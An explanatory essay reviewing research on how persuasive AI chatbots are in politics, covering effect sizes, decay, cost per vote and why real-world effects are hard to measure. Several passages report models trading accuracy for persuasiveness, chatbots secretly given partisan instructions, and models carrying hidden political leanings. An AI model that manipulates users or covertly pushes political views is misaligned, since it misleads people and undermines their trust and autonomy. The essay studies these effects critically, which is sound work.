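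In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Telling models to supply facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from research on human persuasion, such as reframing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

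When Lin and colleagues forbade some of their chatbots to use facts and evidence, the 10.0-point gap in Canada shrank by 5.9 points and the 9.9-point gap in Poland shrank by 7.7.

However, Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark found no overall advantage from the information instructions, which they copied word for word from the 707-issue experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat more persuasive with them, rising from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but GPT-5 fell from 20.4 to 11.0. They also rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with attitude change, while suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. This may partly be because a chatbot is more likely to suggest next steps to someone who already seems convinced.

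Chen and colleagues also question the Canadian and Polish results, because a model forbidden to mention facts could simply become worse at conversation. Information probably explains much of AI's advantage in the experiments where researchers measured it. But an instruction that makes one model more persuasive can nearly halve another model's effect, so an evaluator who tries only one instruction could badly underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

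### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 707-issue experiments, 81% of the AI systems' claims were accurate, according to an automated fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. The methods that made AI more persuasive tended to lower this share. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

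Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more replies would persuade a person most, and had the chatbot send that one. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, this method added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate. The average across all settings was 9.4 points, with 16% inaccurate.

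This doesn't mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of solid ones and adds doubtful ones, which people believe about as readily. In the experiments with expert persuaders, participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

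The loss of accuracy varied by model and by the side the model argued for. Some AI systems in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Vargiu and Nai point out that Lin and colleagues' chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, although the researchers had instructed all of them to stick to facts. Two chatbots could therefore be equally persuasive but leave people with different numbers of false beliefs.

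### The dispute over personalisation

Campaigns have long tried to adapt their messages to each voter, a practice known as microtargeting. AI makes this much cheaper. The evidence that microtargeting works is mixed, although many warnings about AI persuasion assume that it does.

Some evidence suggests that personalisation makes AI more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their own ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used matched messages. But Chen and colleagues, criticising AI developers' own tests, point out that people's ratings of a message are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues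 (2025) found that GPT-4, when given personal details about its conversation partner, persuaded people more successfully than humans did. Separating the effect of the AI from the effect of the personal details requires comparing the same AI with and without them.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of using GPT-4 to change people's attitudes. They ran two experiments with about 3,700 people, on immigration and on teachers' political views. Participants read a general message, read a message based on their answers to earlier questions, had a six-turn argument with GPT-4, or had a "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change their minds. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither personalisation nor conversation was clearly better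 than the general message.

The experiments by Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from personalisation. The 707-issue experiments were large enough to find one. In these, personalised models received a participant's starting opinion, written reasons and, in some versions, nine further details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect. In Poland, removing personalisation reduced Lin and colleagues' 9.9-point gap by 1.6 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9, so this result is weak evidence either way.

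These results are compatible on personalisation but not on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 2.9 to 3.6 points more persuasive than reading a message from it. Argyle and colleagues should have been able to detect a difference of that size but did not. They used an older model, which may have been worse at arguing over several turns.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that studies of personalisation disagree because they use personal details in different ways. The gains may also be small because any chatbot adapts to what people tell it during the conversation, so even the "non-personalised" versions were partly personal. In the experiments, the AI also had far less information than an assistant might have after months of private conversations. The results are good evidence that a short profile adds little, but they don't show how much a long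 history would add.

### From opinions to actions

Nearly all these experiments measured opinions, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions in a study of 14,779 UK adults. AI systems tried to persuade participants to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. To be counted as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and submit the form.

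In the first experiment, people who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. The AI also raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus that participants could give away. In the second experiment, which used newer models and instructions designed to produce action, the difference in signing was 19.7 percentage points.

The researchers also found that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight sets of instructions in the second. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one. These correlations compare versions of the AI, not people, so they don't show that a person's opinions are unrelated to their actions.

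The correlations are also very uncertain because there are so few versions to compare. By the standard formula, their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The results for particular instructions are more convincing. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of the eight at producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the AI could choose freely among all the techniques.

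The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signatures mainly among people who did. A test of attitudes might therefore barely detect the effect of an AI that persuades supporters to act.

A developer that tests attitudes alone might therefore conclude that the information-heavy version of a model was the most dangerous, when other versions were better at getting people to act. It might also train the model to make fewer factual claims, see the model's score fall, and wrongly assume that its power over behaviour had fallen too. Attitude tests may still get some large comparisons right, since AI beat professional canvassers both at changing opinions and at raising money. But a test for comparing models or safeguards needs to measure the kind of action the developer is worried about. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example,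 measured behaviour as well as beliefs.

Signing a petition is easy and takes only a minute or two. These experiments can't show whether a chatbot would have a similar effect on harder decisions, such as whether to vaccinate a child or whom to vote for.

### What was left months later

Several teams contacted their participants again to see how much of the change remained.

| Experiment | Delay | Share of the original effect left |
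|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, US immigration policy | 5 weeks | About 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK policies with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | More than 1 month | 26–34% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, 2,782 people from the experiments with expert persuaders rated their attitudes again, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

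It is uncertain how much of the effect in the US candidate experiment lasted. The usual figure of one third comes from comparing each person's change of opinion after a month with the same person's change straight after the conversation. When Lin and colleagues compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly, 26% of the gap remained after a month, and this remaining gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The original gap was only 2.9 points, and 16% of participants did not return for the follow-up.

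The four experiments differ in their issues, models and participants, so the table does not show how a single effect decays over time. Participants also mostly had one conversation on each subject, and repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect.

### Are participants just being polite?

Paid participants may guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The purpose of these experiments would often be easy to guess. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

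Hackenburg and colleagues argue that their follow-up counts against this explanation, because participants who were only being polite would have little reason to still be polite ten months later. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but the 11 points that disappeared could have been either real changes of opinion that faded or polite answers.

Donations are a better test because they cost participants money. In their fourth study, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6p more. Some participants may well have given a few pence to please the researchers, but that wish should have been about equally strong in the AI and fundraiser groups, because both had just heard an appeal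 for the same charity and neither knew for certain whether its partner was human. It is therefore unlikely to explain the 14.7p difference between them. About four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect an effect on a new donation.

Politeness also doesn't explain why the slowed-down AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version. Both argued for the same policies, so polite participants should have agreed with both equally. The petitions also required people to give their real names and email addresses, which they are unlikely to do just to be polite.

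Demand effects are therefore a poor explanation for the differences between persuaders. They could still inflate every persuader's effect relative to the neutral chat, including AI's 13.9 points, because the control group heard no argument to politely agree with.

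## How much of a laboratory effect survives in a real population?

AI's persuasive effect is smaller in an election than in an experiment. Most people never start a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and those who do may be less attentive than paid participants. Some of the change in people's views fades before polling day, and rival campaigns push other voters the opposite way. Some of the people a chatbot persuades would have met another persuader if the chatbot had not existed. Researchers have measured the fading fairly well, but for most of the other factors they have only small trials, surveys or expert guesses.

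### Getting people to talk

Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025 to find out how many people would talk to a chatbot without being recruited for a study. One advertisement offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

People sound more willing than that in surveys. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and the UK how interested they would be, from 1 to 7, in talking to a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The average was 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in the UK, just below the midpoint of 4. But expressing interest takes no effort, so the Meta trial is probably the better guide to behaviour, even though it tested only one advertisement. Chen and colleagues suspect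 that other advertisers would get a lower response, because people respond more readily to a university.

Participants in the survey were about as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human campaigner (a difference of 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in the UK). But they rated outreach by AI more than half a point less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it. A campaign could therefore recruit as many people with chatbots as with canvassers and still lose goodwill, which experiments on attitudes don't measure. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the chatbot, so it might reach some voters who would turn a canvasser away.

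The Meta trial also roughly quantifies the argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. About 113 people saw the advertisement for every one who wrote two messages. To match the total effect of an advertisement that contained the campaign's argument, the chatbot would have needed to be more than 100 times as persuasive per person. This overstates the chatbot's disadvantage, since many people counted as seeing a Facebook advertisement scroll straight past it.

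### Attention outside the laboratory

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, participants had to watch the campaign videos and were told to pay careful attention. The researchers therefore asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would remain if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer among the 12 who replied was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. For a video that raised support for a policy by 13 points in the experiment, that range implies that the ad would raise support by 0.1 to 8 points.

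There is no comparable estimate for chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues call the long conversations in their experiments "demanding to reproduce outside a paid-survey context". When Chen and colleagues offered $1 on Meta, 102 people wrote to the chatbot, but 29 stopped after one message. Judging by the transcripts, participants from Prolific also seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those from Meta. But someone who has chosen to talk to a chatbot may well concentrate harder than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start, so chatbots could keep more of their laboratory effect than ads do.

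Felix Simon, who co-wrote *Don't Panic Yet*, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people will avoid or discount chatbots whose messages they dislike, as they already do with politicians and news outlets. That seems likely for a chatbot with an obvious allegiance. But knowing that a message comes from AI may not be enough to make people discount it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

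### Fading and cancelling out

In the longest follow-up so far, 1.9 of an initial 12.9 points remained after five to ten months. Suppose that AI systems hold persuasive conversations with 10% of a population and that 1.9 points last. The average shift across the whole population is then:

0.10 × 1.9 = 0.19 points

This assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction. If 60% of the persuasion favours one side and 40% favours the other, and both sides are equally good at it, most of the shift cancels out:

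(0.60 − 0.40) × 0.19 = 0.038 points

About 0.3% of the original 12.9 points remains, before any reduction for shorter attention. The 10% and the 60–40 split are invented, and the 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3, which would put the net shift between 0.008 and 0.066 points.

A campaign would also try to talk to people closer to the election. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the effect remained after one month. If the conversations took place a month before the election and the effect faded at that rate, about 5.2 of the 12.9 points would last until polling day, and the net shift would be 0.10 points instead of 0.038. The split between the two sides matters even more, because if only one side had persuasive AI, nothing would cancel out and the shift would be 0.52 points.

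The number of votes that an attitude shift changes depends on where people start on the scale. If everyone who scores 70 moves to 72, nobody changes sides, but the same shift among people near 50 could change many votes. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, preference scores and voting intentions happened to shift by similar amounts, but the ratio between the two would be different in an electorate with fewer undecided voters. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitude shifts do not reliably predict actions such as signing a petition.

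### What the chatbot replaces

A campaign that stops using chatbots will probably try to persuade voters in other ways, such as emails, ads or paid influencers. In a 2026 essay, Tappin argues that the effect of chatbots on society is the difference between what they do and what these alternatives would have done to the same people.

The size of this difference depends on what voters would otherwise have seen. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points compared with no persuasion, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. For voters who would otherwise have watched the video, the chatbot therefore adds only 6.8 points, about a third of its effect compared with no persuasion. For voters whom no campaign would have reached, it adds the full 20.3 points. If the chatbot's audience were split evenly between these groups, the average gain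 would be about 13.6 points.

Nobody knows the real mixture. Tappin suspects that far fewer people would spend five to ten minutes discussing politics with a persuasive AI than would watch a 15- or 30-second ad. If so, a campaign that moved its whole budget from ads to chatbots could persuade fewer people in total, even if a conversation were more persuasive than an ad.

The harm a chatbot does also depends on the quality of what it replaces. Political ads are full of spin and selective evidence, so a chatbot that gets a fifth of its facts wrong isn't necessarily worse for voters than the ads they would have seen. The alternatives may also change as AI spreads. Tappin's example is a friend you would once have called, who may now be busy talking to a chatbot.

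### The price of a vote

Chen and colleagues combined exposure, attention and decay in a single estimate of what it costs to win a vote. They released it in 2025, and the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published the paper in 2026. The calculation is:

cost per vote = cost per person reached ÷ (lasting effect in the experiment × share of that effect that survives outside it)

For the lasting effect, they used 5 percentage points. After five weeks, the chatbot and the video each still had roughly that effect on support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Because this measures support for a policy, "vote" here loosely means a person who supports a policy because of the campaign.

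For ads, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view, which practitioners reported from the 2024 campaign. They assumed that 1% of the laboratory effect would survive. Each view would then produce 0.0005 votes, so each vote would cost $100.

For chatbots, they ran a small trial, spending $199.74 on Meta ads and offering users no payment. This produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Including 5 cents for computing, each conversation cost $3.68. They assumed that the full laboratory effect would survive, so that each conversation would produce 0.05 votes, at a cost of $74 per vote. The cost per vote fell to $53 when they offered users $1 on Meta, and to $48 when they recruited through Prolific.

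On these figures, chatbots are cheaper than ads. But the calculation assumes that ads keep 1% of their effect and chatbots keep 100%, which favours chatbots by a factor of 100. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they could be overstating what chatbots would achieve. The last column of the table, which is not their calculation, applies the experts' median of 14% to both methods.

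| Method | Cost per person reached | Cost per vote as published (ads keep 1%, chatbots 100%) | Cost per vote if both keep 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ads | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | $74 | about $530 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | about $380 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | about $340 |

If ads and chatbots lose the same share of their laboratory effect, chatbots cost about 50 to 75 times as much per vote as ads. Ads still cost less per vote than all three chatbot methods if the chatbots keep their full laboratory effect and ads keep only 2.1% of theirs, so the ranking reverses even without a discount for chatbots. The cost per vote also depends on the price of ads. Chen and colleagues also had Google data that put non-skippable ads at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, an ad campaign would pay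 only about $5 to $16 per vote even if 99% of the laboratory effect disappeared.

Chen and colleagues chose 1% because campaigns often have minimal effects in the field and experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. But the field evidence covers canvassing as well as advertising, so it is also a reason to doubt how much conversations persuade people.

Newer models are more persuasive, but not by enough to restore the published ranking. In the 2026 benchmark, the chatbots' effect was about 1.5 times the video's. If that advantage lasted, the chatbot figures in the last column would fall to roughly $230 to $350, still far above $7.

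A vote for a presidential candidate would probably cost more than these estimates suggest. Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots produced a 3.1-point gap in voting intentions, so each chatbot may have shifted intentions by about 1.5 points. If a quarter of that shift lasted, each conversation would win an average of 0.004 votes. Each vote would then cost about $600 to $900, before reducing the effect to account for shorter attention.

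Finding enough people is another problem. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and Chen and colleagues estimate that having a chatbot talk to every one of them would yield 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta ad to 130 million adults would yield 57,000. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes at the 1% rate. With a 14% rate for both chatbots and YouTube, their totals become about 8,000 and 294,000 votes.

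None of these dollar figures is a reliable forecast. The main trial produced only 55 conversations, some of which may have been a single message, while the median participant in the experiments wrote four messages. Recruitment could also become much cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to converse with voters by text message, which would make advertisements unnecessary if enough people reply.

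### The record of ordinary campaigns

Sceptics can point to decades of attempts to change votes by other means. Kalla and Broockman's 49 field experiments, which included conversations with canvassers, put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising in US general elections at zero. They found effects in two unusual situations: when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters, and when campaigns contacted people long before the election and measured the result immediately. The effects of early contact faded.

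Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), whom Hackenburg and colleagues cite, ran 59 experiments that showed political ads to people in surveys. The effects were small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver", as their title puts it. They were small even though the experiments, unlike a real campaign, did not have to get people to watch the ads. The effects also varied little across ads and viewers, which counts against the idea that AI could transform campaigning by finding the perfect ad for each voter.

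In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was about twice as persuasive as professional canvassers. If canvassers change almost no votes in a presidential election, doubling their effect would still change very few. AI might succeed where canvassers fail, for instance because it can produce a relevant fact for every objection, but Lin and colleagues' chatbots also moved US voters only slightly.

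*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* extends the sceptical argument to AI as a whole. Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them, and most people consume little political news. They do not conclude that AI is politically harmless, and they expect its largest effects where it helps poorly resourced groups produce content and monitor people, and where governments that control AI development build their own narratives into the models.

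### Chatbots that people seek out

All the costs above assume that a campaign has to buy people's attention. But hundreds of millions of people now open a chatbot every week for their own reasons, and some ask it about politics. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) collects several surveys of this use. In the week before the 2024 UK election, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for information about it. By March 2026, 46% of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally, and 39% had used it at least rarely to understand politics.

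These surveys weaken the sceptics' argument about exposure, but less than they appear to. The 39% includes people who have asked a chatbot only one question about politics, and most people in that 39% are talking to a general assistant that has no instruction to change their minds.

Still, a very small influence would be enough to matter at this scale. If conversations with chatbots left 39% of people half a point further to one side, the average shift across the population would be 0.195 points, about the same as from a campaign that reached 10% of people and left them 1.9 points further. Opposing campaigns would not necessarily cancel this shift. A popular model with a leaning has the same leaning for all its users, and only a rival model with a different leaning, or some other source, would push opinion the other way.

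### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Several recent experiments suggest that ordinary chatbot answers can have this kind of influence. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which people read summaries that popular chatbots had written in response to simple questions about historical events. The summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the summaries were accurate. This is plausible because any short account of a strike or a protest must leave out most of the facts, and the choice of facts can favour one side.

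Other researchers deliberately biased chatbots. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 336 people to decide whether to change US defence spending. Some talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one that framed the issue around particular values, without open partisanship or false information. The framing alone significantly changed people's budgets. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, researchers secretly added instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to everything participants typed. The chatbots influenced participants' opinions on subjects such as covenant marriage and the Lacey Act of 1900.

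That last experiment used obscure subjects because participants were unlikely to have firm views on them, so the result is weak evidence about attitudes to a famous candidate. It does resemble a common use of chatbots, asking about unfamiliar subjects. The Yale study is closest to everyday use because it tested the chatbots' normal answers. Its practical importance depends on Tappin's question of what people would have read instead, since textbooks and newspaper articles also contain only a selection of the facts.

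Developers can change these leanings, deliberately or by accident. Metaxa and Engler note that chatbots tend to favour the government more when people write to them in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This fits the concern Nyhan and colleagues raise about state control. Such influence doesn't require a campaign, an advertising budget or voters who have agreed to a debate.

### Repeated conversations

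Almost all estimates of decay come from people who had one conversation on a subject, while regular users may return to the same assistant for years. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who study partisan media have generally accepted that the effect of a single exposure fades quickly and that repeated exposures add up.

Repeated conversations could sustain a much larger shift than a single conversation leaves behind. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each conversation adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives from one month to the next. The shift is 10 points after the first conversation, falls to 4 before the second, and then rises to 14. It eventually levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 16.7 points, after each conversation and falls to about 6.7 before the next. If the person had stopped after one conversation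 and 14% of the effect had lasted, as in the longest follow-up, only 1.4 points would remain.

The assumption that every conversation adds 10 points is generous, because people will have heard many of the arguments before. Chen and colleagues, however, expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future experiments.

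## Why can't the effect be read from election results or platform data?

Bias makes it hard to measure AI's effect from election results or a platform's records of who saw what, though this seems simpler than scaling up from experiments to an electorate, which requires many assumptions. Bias is an error that stays the same however much data researchers collect. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high will still do so after a thousand weighings. Noise is a separate problem, and it shrinks as samples grow.

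### One election, held once

An election result is a single number with many causes. Suppose polls put a candidate at 49.8% and she wins 50.3%. The extra half point could come from her campaign's chatbot, a late news story, good weather or an error in the polls. Polls also can't show how the election would have gone without AI, because any poll taken after the chatbot was launched already includes some of its effect.

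*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that to learn what social media does to a society, researchers would have to randomise access for whole societies "or (ideally) worlds". Some researchers have instead used natural comparisons, such as places that happened to get internet access earlier than others. These studies fairly consistently link social media to more hate crime, lower trust and more support for populists. But this comparison is no longer possible once everyone has the technology. Chatbots are even harder to study this way, because anyone with an internet connection could start using ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and the places that took it up fastest probably also differ from other places in age, income and education.

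### Who sees the message

People who encounter AI content differ from people who do not, and the difference can look like an effect of the content, a problem researchers call selection. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about two parties' tax plans is probably less decided than the average voter. Undecided voters change their minds more often, so a survey would show more switching among chatbot users even if the chatbots had no influence.

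They can try to correct for it by comparing people who are alike in every recorded respect. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested how well that works, using 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook with a median of about 7.3 million users. The researchers took the experimental results as the right answers, then set the control groups aside and tried to recover the same answers by comparing users who had seen an ad with eligible users who had not.

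The data included more than 5,000 facts about each user, such as age, interests, earlier purchases and Facebook's prediction of how likely the person was to respond. One method, matching, compared users with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, also predicted who would respond and used both predictions to correct the comparison. The table gives the median lift, the percentage increase in a response among people who saw the ad.

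| Response | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose people who saw an ad made 105 purchases and would have made 100 without it, a lift of 5%. A method would arrive at 24% if it estimated that they would have made only about 85 without the ad. That estimate is too low because Facebook tends to show ads to people who are likely to respond, and even 5,000 facts don't fully capture how it chooses them.

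Gordon and colleagues see this as more a "data problem" than a "model problem". Advertisers bid for each ad space in an automatic auction. To correct for the selection, a platform would have to record what determined whether the ad entered each auction, whether it won, and whether the user scrolled far enough to see it. Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, and the researchers doubt that any platform could justify the expense when randomised experiments are cheaper.

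Political ads have the same problem. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that most ads on those platforms in the 2020 US presidential race went to the parties' own supporters. Comparing people who saw Trump's ads with people who didn't would largely compare his supporters with everyone else. Chatbot users do much of the selecting themselves by choosing what to discuss, and their reasons may not be recorded.

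### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of a real influence campaign without an experiment is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on social media. The researchers surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected the posts of every account these users followed. They then checked whether users with more of the agency's posts in their timelines had changed their views more.

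The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian agency's posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. One per cent of the users, or about 15 people in this sample, accounted for 70% of all exposures. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, users had an average of 4 Russian posts a day in their timelines, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

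The study compared each person's later views with their earlier ones, which removes fixed differences between people, such as lifelong party loyalty, but not differences in how people were likely to change. Someone who already preferred Trump in April could only stay with him or move away. If such people saw most of the Russian posts, this ceiling could hide a real effect on the few others who saw them. Eady and colleagues say that nobody can confidently call their estimates causal.

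If the estimates are causal, exposure changed Trump's vote among Twitter users by −0.18 points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. A switched vote counts twice in the margin, so at the top of that range the margin among Twitter users would have moved by 1.56 points. Only about 21% of US adults used Twitter. If the same was true of Wisconsin's voters, the statewide margin would have moved by about 0.3 points, less than half of Trump's 0.77-point lead there. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Twitter posts alone did not decide Wisconsin, as long as selection did not hide a larger effect.

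### Exposure that nobody recorded

Eady and colleagues could see which posts were available in a person's timeline, but not which ones the person read. They had no data on Facebook, or on the same messages passed on by email or in conversation. Facebook estimated that 126 million people could have seen Russian content on its platform over two years.

AI persuasion will often leave researchers even fewer traces. A campaign's chatbot may work by text message, and a voter may copy its answer into a family WhatsApp group, where encryption prevents Meta from reading it. A small model running on someone's laptop leaves no record with any company.

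Missing records make an effect look smaller because some people in the "unexposed" group did receive the message. Suppose that a conversation with a persuasive chatbot moves people 4 points, and that one company's records show that 10% of voters had one. Of the other 90%, suppose 30% had a similar conversation elsewhere. The "unexposed" group has then moved by an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, so comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 2.8 points instead of 4.

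The error in the population effect is much larger. A researcher who trusts the records would calculate 0.10 × 2.8 = 0.28 points. But 37% of voters actually had such a conversation, so the average shift across all voters was 0.37 × 4 = 1.48 points, about five times as much. Collecting records on ten times as many voters would not reduce the error.

### When the control group moves too

Random assignment solves selection bias, but it doesn't prevent people in the two groups from influencing each other. Suppose 1,000 users have an average support for a policy of 50 on a 100-point scale. A chatbot talks to 500 of them, and their average rises to 52. Each of them then discusses the policy with a different friend in the other half, and the friends' average also rises to 52. Comparing the two groups now shows no effect, although average support has risen by 2 points.

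| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 500 users who talked to the chatbot | 50 | 52 |
| 500 friends who did not | 50 | 52 |
| Difference between the groups | 0 | 0 |

The experiment's estimated effect is zero, although the whole population moved two points. A larger sample would only make that estimate more precise. The researchers could notice that both groups had risen, but they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in the news had caused it, because they have no population without the chatbot to compare with.

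This is the extreme case of interference, in which one person's treatment changes another's outcome. If friends picked up only half of the shift, the experiment would measure an effect of 1 point while the population moved 1.5. Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If users annoyed their friends so much that the friends moved one point the other way, the experiment would measure 3 points while the population moved only half a point.

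Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to an experiment on a power grid. If engineers overload a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they overload many, the whole grid goes down, including the substations in the control group. In both cases there is little difference between the overloaded and control groups, so someone who looked only at that difference would conclude that overloading does not cause blackouts.

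On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook showed most of its adult US users a banner reminding them to vote. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched about 15 million users to public voting records. Compared with a small control group, people assigned to see the banner and posts about friends who had voted were 0.24 percentage points more likely to vote (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). But each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by a further 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends on average.

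Because 98% of users were assigned to the banner, nearly all the friends of people in both the banner and control groups were too. On these figures, friends raised turnout by about half a percentage point in both groups, so comparing the groups could not reveal this effect. Jones and colleagues found it only by counting how many of each person's friends had been in the banner group. They estimate that the messages brought about 90,000 people to the polls directly and another 180,000 through friends. Their estimates for a similar message in 2010 were 60,000 and 280,000.

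A reminder to vote may spread more easily than an opinion about a policy, so these ratios don't apply to chatbots, but they make it risky to assume that the effect on friends is zero. Gordon and colleagues assumed this for their Facebook ads. That seems reasonable for most shopping, but people talk about elections more than about most products.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics work with its researchers on experiments that changed what consenting users saw. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

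In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, they found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on people's beliefs or opinions, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%, and none of eight attitude measures changed detectably among the 23,377 participants.

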